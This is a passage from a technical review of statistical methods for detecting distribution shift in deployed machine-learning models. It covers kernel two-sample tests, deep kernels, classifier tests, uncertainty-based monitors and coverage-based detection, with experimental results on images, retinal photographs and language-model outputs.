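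power ≈ Φ(√n · J − r/(√n · σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so in large windows the power depends almost entirely on J.

Suppose one kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.04 with σ = 0.4, and another gives 0.02 with σ = 0.1. The first has the larger MMD, but its J is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the second. With 400 inputs per window, the leading term is 2 for the first kernel and 4 for the second, and the first would need four times as many inputs to match the second. Training for MMD alone would therefore pick the worse kernel. It could also increase MMD without limit by multiplying the kernel by a constant, which scales squared MMD and σ by the same factor and leaves the test unchanged.

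### Why the data must be split

Estimating J takes samples from both windows, so the network has to train on recent data. Testing on the same data would produce false alarms, because a large network can memorize which window each training image came from and make the windows look completely different even if nothing has changed. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) notes that a test that chooses its kernel this way overfits and rejects far too often. Shuffling does not fix this, because the kernel is tuned to the actual split of the data and not to the shuffled ones. Retraining the network after every shuffle would fix it, but 999 shuffles would take 999 extra training runs.

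Liu and colleagues instead train the kernel on one part of each window, then freeze it and run the permutation test on the rest. This makes the test valid but leaves less data for each step. The kernel overfits if there are too few training inputs, and the test loses power if there are too few test inputs. Their theory suggests that the number of training inputs should grow roughly as N^(3/4), where N is the total, so the share used for training should fall as more data become available.

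Splitting is unnecessary when the kernel is trained on other data. For example, a hospital that has upgraded a scanner before could train a kernel on images from before and after that upgrade, then use it to test every later window in full. The kernel would detect similar upgrades well but might detect other shifts poorly.

### Classifiers as a special case of MMD

A more familiar way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Better-than-chance accuracy on inputs it has not seen is evidence that the samples come from different distributions. A classifier that is right on 60 of 100 held-out inputs, half from each sample, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Liu and colleagues show that this classifier two-sample test is an MMD test with an unusual kernel.

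Let f(x) be the classifier's score, with a positive score meaning "reference". Define k(x,y) as 1/4 if both scores are positive and 0 otherwise. Let a be the share of reference inputs with a positive score and b the share of recent inputs with one. The average similarity is a²/4 within the reference distribution, b²/4 within the recent one and ab/4 between them, so

MMD² = a²/4 + b²/4 − 2ab/4 = (a−b)²/4.

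The classifier's accuracy is the average of a and 1−b, which is 1/2 + (a−b)/2. The MMD is therefore the distance between the accuracy and 1/2. For example, if the classifier labels 60% of reference inputs and 40% of recent inputs as "reference", its accuracy is 0.6 and the MMD is 0.1.

This kernel discards the classifier's confidence, so a confident score counts the same as a borderline one. The kernel k(x,y) = f(x)f(y) keeps the confidence, and MMD is the difference between the average scores in the two windows. In both cases, the classifier reduces each input to one number before the test begins. A deep kernel keeps a list of features, and the test can use the best combination of them on the held-out data.

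Liu and colleagues compared these methods on images. One task was to distinguish handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset from images made by a generative network. Another was to distinguish CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, from CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect a new test set of the same kind. The table shows how often each test detected the difference at the 0.05 level:

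| Test | Digits, 200 per sample | Digits, 400 per sample | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel | 56% | 100% | 74% |
| Classifier, average score | 23% | 71% | 53% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 19% | 65% | 45% |
| Gaussian kernel with trained bandwidth | 19% | 36% | 32% |

For the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, each method was trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031. The result matters because image classifiers are noticeably less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, yet an earlier classifier test had found no significant difference between the two sets of images.

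Much of the deep kernel's advantage came from its training objective. Its average power over four datasets was 0.76 when Liu and colleagues trained the network to maximize J, but only 0.60 when they trained it as an ordinary classifier and then used its features in the same kernel. Training the simple product kernel f(x)f(y) to maximize J also raised its power, from 0.66 to 0.70. On particle-physics data with 3,000 inputs per sample, however, the deep kernel and the classifier's average score had almost the same power, 0.40.

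### Keeping all the data for the test

Two well-known methods avoid splitting the data by fixing a collection of simple kernels in advance and combining them. MMDAgg runs a separate test for each kernel and raises an alarm if any of them rejects. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it makes each test stricter by an amount estimated from resampled data. When the kernels respond to similar differences, this loses less power than a Bonferroni correction, which doesn't account for the overlap.

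MMD-FUSE combines the estimates themselves. In the form given by *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025), the statistic is

(1/λ) log [average over k of exp(λ · MMD²_k)].

The result is close to the average of the estimates when λ is small and close to their maximum when λ is large. For estimates of 0.01 and 0.05 and λ = 100, it is 0.043. The paper argues against taking the maximum itself, because the maximum rises as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant, and because the scale of MMD varies with the bandwidth. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* divides each estimate by a measure of scale that shuffling does not change before combining them. The permutation test recomputes the combined statistic after every shuffle, so its threshold accounts for the number of kernels.

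*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) measured the loss from splitting the data. Every method received the same data, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. One task was Blob, with 360 points from each distribution. The other compared 200 images covering all ten handwritten digits with 200 from a set without 4s, 6s or 8s, all reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

| Test | Uses all data for the test? | Blob | Missing digits |
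|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, median rule | Yes | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth chosen on half the data | No | 0.557 | 0.091 |
| Random-forest classifier trained on half the data | No | 0.559 | 0.433 |
| MMD-FUSE | Yes | 0.931 | 0.622 |
| MMDAgg | Yes | 0.935 | 0.585 |
| English and colleagues' own test | Yes | 0.999 | 0.769 |

On Blob, the median rule did no better than chance, as in the rotation experiment with musical representations. Choosing the bandwidth of a single Gaussian kernel on half the data helped a lot, but the test still missed the difference 44% of the time (a power of 0.557). When English and colleagues supplied 360 extra points per distribution just for choosing the bandwidth, power rose to 0.962. MMDAgg came within three percentage points of that without extra data.

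English and colleagues' own test also involves no learning from the data. It pairs every reference input with every recent one and forms two noisy weighted averages of each pair, one closer to the reference input and one closer to the recent input. If both windows come from the same distribution, swapping the members of a pair makes no difference, so the two sets of averages have the same distribution. The test measures how far the sets differ, repeats this for several kinds of noise and weighting, and sets the threshold by shuffling. It takes considerably more computation than a single kernel, and they have tried it only on these two simple benchmarks.

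These results come from data with 2 and 49 dimensions, where a fixed kernel on the raw input has a good chance of detecting a shift. On larger images, learning a kernel can be worth the data set aside for it. *DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) splits the data and learns several kernels at once. It reports higher power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and Liu's deep kernel on Blob, on real versus generated digits, and on ImageNet versus ImageNetV2, two collections of ordinary photographs. Some random sets of 5 kernels beat the full set of 20, so using more kernels is not always better.

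Kernels whose MMD² estimates rise and fall together add little to each other, so the DUAL method trains its kernels to maximize n²UᵀΣ⁻¹U, where U is the list of estimates and Σ is their covariance matrix when there is no shift. This favors kernels that respond strongly to the shift without duplicating each other. On the held-out data, the test keeps only the components whose sign matches their sign in training. Without a shift, about half of them pass this check by chance, and the test's threshold accounts for that.

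Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, also split their data, even though this leaves less for the test itself. They train a network on one part to predict the difference between a recent input and a reference input from a blend of the two. If the distribution has not changed, the blend carries no information about the direction of the difference, so predictions on the held-out data should agree with the real differences no better than chance. They report particularly good results on images from different sources.

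Other methods recover some of the lost data. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) learns a weighting of fixed kernels on all the data and corrects the test threshold to account for this. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses cross-fitting, which trains a classifier on all but one part of the data, scores the part left out, and repeats this for each part so that every input contributes to the test. The test is valid only if training is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training input barely changes the classifier. This stability is hard to guarantee for a large network.

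*A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) proposes learning part of the representation without using labels for which window each input came from. In principle, a representation learned entirely this way needs no data split, because shuffling the window labels does not change it. The median rule needs no split for the same reason.

Most of these experiments used samples of equal size, but a deployed monitor typically has a large reference window and a small recent one. Splitting 10 recent images into 5 for training and 5 for testing would leave too few for either step, however much reference data was available. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns only from the reference window. It divides the window into three parts and uses the first to build several scores of how unusual an input is, including the input's distance from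 the reference mean, its distance from its nearest neighbors and its similarity to particular reference inputs.

The method uses the second part of the reference window to measure how each score behaves on normal data, so that it can put all the scores on the same scale. It then averages each score over the recent inputs, squares the averages and adds them up. Because of the squaring, a window of unusually typical inputs also counts as evidence of shift. To get a p-value, the method shuffles the recent inputs with the third part of the reference window. The test uses all the recent inputs, and the network can compute everything else the test needs before they arrive.

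### Where to run the test

A deployed classifier's representations were learned before the recent window was collected, so the test can use them without data splitting or further training. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes a simple version, which compares the average representation in the two windows. The network processes each image once, and every shuffle reuses the stored results. Liu and colleagues point out that this approach depends on whether features learned for another task also reflect the shift. A test on output probabilities can also miss a shift, because the final layer can discard changes in the representation.

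The founding comparison, Rabanser and colleagues' *Failing Loudly*, applied ten kinds of shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10. These included random noise, rotation and zoom, the removal of images of one class, and adversarial changes, which are tiny pixel alterations computed to make a network misclassify the image. Most came in versions affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 recent images, and Rabanser and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on five random divisions of the data.

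They ran the tests on raw pixels and on several compressed versions of each image. Principal component analysis keeps the 32 directions in which the training images vary most. A random projection keeps 32 random combinations of pixels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, from which a second network can reconstruct it. They tried one trained autoencoder and one with random, untrained weights. For BBSD, they used the ten output probabilities of a trained image classifier. On each representation they ran both MMD, with the median rule, and separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of shifts detected:

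| Representation | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 38% | 59% |
| Output probabilities (BBSD) | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

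BBSD with separate tests was the best method overall, and MMD did best on the untrained autoencoder. Most of the other differences at 1,000 images are too small to matter. With 10,000 images, BBSD's lead over separate tests on the untrained autoencoder shrank to two percentage points (79% against 77%). Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on that many images because it required too much computation. Using only the predicted class instead of all ten probabilities lowered detection to 46% at 1,000 images, so much of the information was in the confidence of the predictions.

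With 1,000 images, the output probabilities were the best representation for the separate tests and the worst for MMD. A likely reason is that an accurate classifier gives most images probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If a typical confidence drops from 0.999 to 0.99, the order of the values changes greatly, which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects, but the distances that a Gaussian kernel uses hardly change. The representation and the test therefore have to be chosen together.

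BBSD began as a test for label shift, and it has a theoretical justification for that use. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images with a disease and 90% of those without. If 10% of patients have the disease, the classifier predicts disease for 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of them. If 20% have it, the classifier predicts disease for 26%. A classifier's confusion matrix lists how often it predicts each class for each true class. If this matrix is invertible, different class frequencies always produce different prediction frequencies. Rabanser and colleagues showed that BBSD also works well for many shifts outside this theory.

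With 1,000 images, BBSD detected the weakest random noise in only 10% of comparisons, and MMD on the untrained autoencoder detected it in 7%. BBSD's rate did not improve when the window increased to 10,000 images. Each rate comes from just 30 comparisons, so 10% means three detections, which is not far above the expected number of false alarms.

The other hard case was class removal. With 1,000 images, MMD detected only 30% of these shifts and BBSD 40%. Some of the shifts were very small. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers that class's share of the data from 10% to about 9.1%. A window of 1,000 images would then contain about 91 from that class instead of 100, but chance alone makes the count vary by about 9. Even a test that counted the true labels would usually miss a change of this size.

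In 2026, Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study. They ran separate tests on pixels and on random projections, and MMD on pixels. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. For MMD on 1,000 images, the difference was within one point. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for random projections. This is good evidence that the original measurements are reliable, but the replication did not include the two best methods, BBSD and autoencoders.

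In their breakdown by type of shift, the separate tests on pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, and MMD on pixels detected 7%. In the original study, BBSD detected 83% of adversarial shifts across both datasets. This makes sense because adversarial changes are designed to alter the network's output while barely altering the pixels. MMD on pixels was better than the separate tests at detecting class removal. It detected 60% of these shifts on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the separate tests detected at most 27% and 13%.

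### Retinal images

Koch and colleagues tested whether the same methods can detect the subtler shifts that can occur in medical data. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. In each experiment, the reference images came from the full mix of patients, while the recent images all belonged to one subgroup, such as photographs of women, of patients with other eye diseases, or of barely adequate quality. They compared a classifier test, a deep kernel, and BBSD on the outputs of a network that grades diabetic eye disease.

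The classifier test did best overall. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each side, it detected every shift in image quality and every shift toward patients with other eye diseases. BBSD and the deep kernel also detected every shift toward other eye diseases, but they missed some shifts in image quality. BBSD needed no training on recent images, and it detected the shift toward other eye diseases every time with only 100 test images. Koch and colleagues suggest that BBSD works when the shift changes the network's predictions, which other diseases plausibly do.

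The deep kernel needed so much memory that they reduced its images from 512 by 512 pixels to 96 by 96. To check whether this explained its weaker results, they also ran the classifier on the smaller images. With 1,000 training images, the detection rates for 100 and 500 test images were:

| Shift | Classifier, full-size images | Classifier, small images | Deep kernel, small images |
|---|---|---|---|
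| Other eye diseases | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Image quality | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 0.42 |
| Sex | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.18 |

Resolution explains only part of the gap. The deep kernel had the higher detection rate for the shift in ethnicity with 500 test images. It also had the higher rate for the shift in sex, but none of the methods detected that shift reliably at this training size.

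These results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose deep kernels beat classifiers. Koch and colleagues suspect the reason is that researchers know much more about how to train classifiers. In another experiment, they replaced their classifier's ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, with a network of four convolutional layers, similar to the one inside their deep kernel. The classifier's detection rate for shifts in image quality with 500 test images fell from 1.00 to 0.18, below the deep kernel's 0.42. The classifier's advantage therefore probably came largely from its bigger network, and the study provides little evidence about which test is better when the networks are equally good.

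Neither the deep kernel nor BBSD reliably detected the shift in patient sex, and the classifier needed 30,000 training images from each distribution to reach a detection rate of 0.79. The shift was large, with the share of women rising from 60% to 100%, but experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so the differences in the images are slight. A screening program that takes 200 photographs a day would need five months to collect 30,000 recent images, which would limit the classifier's usefulness as a monitor.

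If the program records each patient's sex, a much simpler monitor is enough. When 60% of patients are women, the probability that ten in a row are women is 0.6%, so such a run would suggest a shift. Image tests are most valuable for characteristics that nobody records, and Koch and colleagues note that these are often the important ones.

A shift toward a subgroup is also harder to detect when that subgroup is already common in the reference data. Latin American patients made up about 69% of the training images, and a shift to Latin American patients only was hard to detect. The classifier needed about 2,000 training images to come close to perfect detection, and the other two methods failed. For a shift to white patients only, who were much rarer in the reference data, 100 training images were enough for both the classifier and the deep kernel. Unreadable photographs, which were absent from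 the reference data, were easier still. All three methods detected them perfectly with at most 100 training images and 200 test images from each side.

### Small windows of aerial images

A drone on a search-and-rescue mission cannot wait for thousands of images to detect a shift, so Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. They trained three networks to classify aerial scenes from one dataset and tested them on images of the same kinds of scene from two others. The shift reduced accuracy. A ResNet-18, for example, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new datasets.

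Almansour and Tonguz ran window tests from two open-source libraries on the network's last hidden layer. Detection generally improved with window size, but some methods worked well even with windows of 16 images. One of these was the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap. The best method varied with the network and the dataset. They define the detection rate as the share of shifted windows that a method flags, so a method that raises alarms too readily would also score well.

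They also tried six methods that judge one image at a time. For the ResNet-18 on the harder dataset, their AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. With the threshold set to identify 95% of one kind of image correctly, the methods misclassified between 83% and 88% of the other kind. Scores this weak on single images can still detect shift well when averaged over a window. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.75 means that shifted images score about 0.95 standard deviations higher on average. The average score of 16 images varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same difference becomes 3.8 standard deviations.

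Speed depended on the software as well as the method. The same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in one library than in the other, and MMD took less time than some simpler tests because it ran on a graphics processor. These timings exclude the time needed to fill the window, which can be longer than the computation. A drone that captures one image per second needs 16 seconds to fill even the smallest window.

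### Language-model outputs

Researchers have also applied kernel tests to language models, mainly to detect changes in the model rather than in its inputs. A company that uses a model through a provider's API cannot see whether the provider has compressed or modified it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the completions using MMD.

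The kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). For a single prompt, let P_i(v) and Q_i(v) be the probabilities that the two models put token v at position i. Working through the definition of MMD gives

MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ [P_i(v) − Q_i(v)]²,

and the full statistic averages over prompts. The test therefore has the same weakness as separate tests on single features: it cannot detect a change in how the tokens at different positions go together. It could not tell a model that answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that answers "yes no" or "no yes". The paper accepts this limitation because the kernel works well with small samples. In its experiments, the changes that providers are likely to make, such as storing the model's weights at lower precision, adding a watermark or training the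 model further, tended to produce detectable differences.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a successor, the Rank-based Uniformity Test. For each prompt, the tester draws one completion from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The test scores each completion by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, and records where the provider's completion falls among the local ones. If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely. The test needs the local model's token probabilities, whereas the kernel test needs only text from both sides. *DiFR* itself proposes a stricter check, in which the provider and the tester use the same random seed. The two outputs should then be almost identical, so even one completion can provide strong evidence.

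All these tests depend on using the same prompts on both sides of the comparison. If a monitor compared completions from ordinary use in two months, a change in what people asked would look just like a change in the model. To detect a shift in the prompts, engineers could run a two-sample test on representations of them, as they do for images. Here too, the model's representation may not reflect the change that matters.

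## What predictive uncertainty reveals and misses

An uncertainty monitor measures how uncertain each prediction is with a single score, then checks whether the distribution of scores has changed in the recent window. Because it tests only one variable, it can work on smaller windows than a test on hundreds of activations. It misses any shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

### Measuring uncertainty

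A classifier's last layer computes a score f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σᵣ exp(f_r). Top-class confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Predictive entropy uses all of them:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. With two classes, entropy and confidence rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order. With three classes, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95 nats.

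A network's uncertainty is called aleatoric when the input is ambiguous, like a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not help. It is called epistemic when the training data contained too few similar inputs. A single network's probabilities mix the two. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that attempts to separate them with one ordinary network have failed, although combining entropy with an estimate of how common the input's representation is can capture both in practice.

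The usual way to separate model uncertainty from noise in the data is to compare several predictions for the same input. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) describes the main options. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, which multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and repeats the prediction, setting a new random selection of activations to zero each time. Stochastic depth instead skips whole blocks of layers at random. Sampling only the last layer takes less computation, but *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), which uses disagreement to test for harmful shift, notes that the resulting predictions are less diverse.

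Let p₁, …, p_T be the predictions and p̄ their average. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_t) + disagreement.

The disagreement is zero only if all the predictions are the same. If two networks both give probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 0.69 nats, none of it from disagreement. If one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the total is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement. The first pattern suggests an ambiguous input and the second an unfamiliar one. This is only a rule of thumb, because networks trained on the same data can also agree on an input unlike anything in that data.

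### From scores to a population monitor

The simplest population monitor compares the mean score in the two windows with a t-test, which divides the difference between the means by its standard error. If the hypothetical classifier with easy and hard inputs chooses between two classes, an easy input, with confidence 0.95, has an entropy of 0.20 nats, and a hard one, with confidence 0.60, has 0.67. In the reference window, 80% of inputs are easy, so the mean entropy is 0.80 × 0.199 + 0.20 × 0.673 = 0.29. If the mix changes to 20% easy and 80% hard, the mean rises to 0.58 and accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.67.

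This shift is easy to detect. The entropies in the reference window have a standard deviation of 0.19, so the mean entropy of 25 inputs has a standard error of 0.038, and the rise is 7.5 times that. If the share of hard inputs rose only from 20% to 30%, the mean would rise by 0.047, and the monitor would need about 100 inputs for that rise to reach 2.5 standard errors.

A monitor based on disagreement could miss both shifts. The hard inputs were already in the reference window, and the model's confidence on them matches its accuracy, so they may simply be ambiguous. If every ensemble member gave them a confidence of 0.60, disagreement would stay at zero while accuracy fell by 21 percentage points. Disagreement is better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs than to detecting a larger share of familiar, difficult ones.

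Entropy follows accuracy so closely in this example because each subgroup's accuracy stays equal to its confidence. If accuracy on the hard inputs fell and their confidence did not, the entropy would not change at all. (Calibration measures this match, and shifts often disturb it.)

Comparing means also misses changes that cancel out. Suppose that with a new camera, the model's confidence is 0.914 on every input. The mean entropy is still 0.29, but every input now has that entropy instead of 0.20 or 0.67. In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the entropies, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions would be 0.8 out of a possible 1. *Combine and Conquer (2024)* uses this test to monitor windows of inputs with per-input scores.

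*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching (2024)* also uses the whole distribution of entropies. It replaces each recent entropy with the share of reference entropies at or below it. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method places imaginary bets against this even spread as inputs arrive. Uncertainty has risen if the shares cluster near 1 and fallen if they cluster near 0.

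On real networks, uncertainty scores for single images are often weak evidence of shift. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning (2026)* measured how well top-class confidence separates CIFAR-10 photographs from corrupted versions, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A useless score gets about 50% on this measure when the two sets are equally large. Over 19 types of corruption, an ordinary network averaged 56% at the mildest of five levels and 75% at the strongest. The best method in the comparison reached 59% and 80%. Averaging the scores over a window of images makes up for much of this weakness.

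*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers (2026)* tested a monitor of this kind on the scores of classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. It counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cases, with false-alarm rates between 2% and 10% depending on the classifier. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream. It was slowest, at 94 steps on average, when the classifier was Llama Guard and the new text switched between languages. The paper suggests, but did not test, that Llama Guard's scores hardly respond to such changes in the surface of a text.

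### Shifts that lower entropy

Many monitors raise an alarm only when uncertainty rises, but some shifts lower it. Suppose an animal classifier often confuses wolves with huskies but recognizes cats easily. Each class makes up a third of the reference window, and the mean entropy is 0.6 for wolves, 0.6 for huskies and 0.1 for cats, or 0.43 overall. If wolves disappear from the inputs, the mean falls to 0.35. Predictions for huskies remain as uncertain as before because the network's weights have not changed. An alarm triggered only by a rise will therefore go off less often than it did before the shift.

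Losing a confusing class probably improves accuracy, so an engineer might not mind missing that shift. But entropy can also fall when accuracy falls. Suppose a preprocessing fault makes the hypothetical classifier give its hard inputs a confidence of 0.95, while its accuracy on them drops from 0.60 to 0.50. Mean entropy falls from 0.29 to 0.20, which looks like an improvement, but overall accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.86. A two-sided test would detect this fall in entropy. At the 0.05 level, it requires a change of about 1.96 standard errors, slightly more than the 1.64 required by a one-sided test.

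### Coverage-based detection

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv) bases its detector on selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is too uncertain. The coverage of a confidence threshold is the share of inputs for which the classifier's confidence passes that threshold. If the classifier becomes less confident on new data, coverage falls.

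The preparation uses only the reference window:

1. Compute the confidence of each reference input, here 1 minus its entropy.
2. Choose ten target coverages, spread evenly from 10% up to but not including 100%.
3. For each target, search for a threshold θ whose true coverage, over the whole reference population, is very unlikely to be below the target. At each step of the search, the method counts how many reference inputs pass and calculates a lower bound b on the true coverage from the binomial distribution.
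4. Store the ten pairs of θ and b, and discard the reference window.

The search for one threshold takes about log₂ m steps for m reference inputs, or 16 steps for 49,000 reference images. Each step gets an equal share of an error probability of 0.01, so every bound in the search is correct with at least 99% probability. For a target of 50%, the chosen threshold lets through about 50.7% of the reference images, an extra 0.7 points to allow for chance.

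For each window of k recent inputs, the method computes the share ĉ that pass each threshold. If ĉ is below the bound b, the threshold contributes the shortfall b − ĉ; otherwise, it contributes zero. The violation score V is the sum of these shortfalls divided by ten. For example, if ĉ were 40% at a bound of 50% and 25% at a bound of 30%, with no other shortfalls, V would be (0.10 + 0.05)/10 = 0.015. A t-test then checks whether V is significantly above zero.

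Using several thresholds matters, because the method did relatively poorly when Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried it with a single target coverage. In one example, they took 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the classes of the standard ImageNet dataset. The bound at 90% coverage held, but the bounds at lower coverages did not, and the largest shortfall was at about 40%. This means there were fewer highly confident predictions but no clear increase in the most uncertain ones.

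#### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used 49,000 ImageNet photographs as the reference window and applied shifts to the other 1,000. These included adversarial changes, noise, rotation and zoom, and there were also natural images from ImageNet-O and from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 15 random divisions of the data. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50 by the number of images in the recent window:

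| Method | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based detection | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, output probabilities | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, representations | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| MMD, output probabilities | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMD, representations | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
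| t-test on mean entropy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Coverage-based detection did best on small and medium windows, but its lead over the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on output probabilities had disappeared by 500 images. Results were similar on the other two networks, MobileNetV3-S (a small network designed for phones) and ViT-T (a small vision transformer). With 50 images, the coverage method scored 0.94 on both, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test scored 0.89 on MobileNetV3-S and 0.82 on ViT-T.

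The MMD results are probably worse than they had to be. Comparing every pair of images takes a lot of computation, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran MMD with at most 1,000 reference images, while the other methods used 49,000. They also set the bandwidth with the median rule, which can make it far too wide.

The fairest comparison for the coverage method is the t-test on mean entropy, since both start from the same entropies. On ImageNet-O with 100 images, the t-test scored 0.58, little better than chance, and the coverage method scored 1.00. The advantage must come from using the whole distribution of entropies, not only its mean. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the entropies alone would also use the whole distribution, but it was not among the baselines, which tested each of the 1,000 output probabilities separately with a Bonferroni correction. The experiment therefore gives good support for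 monitoring the distribution of entropy, but much less for using coverage bounds to do so.

An AUROC of 0.78 at 10 images is also less useful than it sounds. With one type of error held to 5%, the other still occurred 84% of the time. That rate fell to 17% at 50 images and to under 1% at 1,000.

Some shifts were much harder to detect than others. All the methods detected ImageNet-A almost perfectly from 10 images. For a slight zoom, which lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, the coverage method scored 0.81, 0.72 and 0.76 with windows of 50, 100 and 200 images. The lower scores with larger windows are most likely noise from the small number of repetitions, so small differences between methods on a single shift mean little.

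#### Running time

With a million reference inputs and a window of 10, coverage-based detection took about 0.0005 seconds per decision, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on output probabilities took 97 seconds. The coverage method uses only its ten stored pairs, so its running time does not depend on the number of reference inputs.

Much of this gap is avoidable, though. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test spends most of its time sorting the reference values, which a program could sort once and store. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions always occurs at one of the recent values, so each decision would need only a quick search for 10 values in each of 1,000 sorted lists. The test would still need more memory, because a million reference inputs with 1,000 probabilities each take up about 4 gigabytes, while the coverage method stores only twenty numbers.

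#### What the bounds guarantee

Even if the distribution has not changed, the recent window can violate some of the bounds and make V nonzero. Bar-Shalom and colleagues reason that all the bounds should hold in this case, but each bound concerns the coverage of the whole reference population, and allows for chance in the reference window but not in the recent one. For example, at the threshold with a bound of 50% and a true coverage of about 50.7%, 12 or fewer of 25 unshifted inputs will pass about 47% of the time, which violates the bound. Even with 1,000 inputs, about a third of unshifted windows violate it. A violation in a small window is therefore almost no evidence of a shift by itself.

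The t-test is meant to allow for chance in the recent window, but it treats the results at different thresholds as independent. A window of 10 inputs and 10 thresholds gives 100 values, which are not independent because an input that passes the strictest threshold also passes all the others. One input that happens to be unusually uncertain therefore lowers coverage at many thresholds at once.

If one threshold has coverage a and a looser one has coverage c, the covariance between passing the first and passing the second is a(1 − c), whereas independence would make it zero. For ten coverages in equal steps from 10% to 91%, these covariances make the variance of the average about 5.5 times what independence implies, so the standard error should be about 2.4 times as large. A test meant to raise false alarms in 5% of small windows would then raise them in roughly 24%. The real rate should be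 higher still, because V counts shortfalls but ignores surpluses, so it can never be negative.

This problem does not undermine the AUROC figures, which depend only on whether shifted windows tend to score higher than unshifted ones. But an engineer should not rely on the method's p-value as reported. A simple remedy is to base the alarm on the values of V in known good batches that were not used to set the thresholds.

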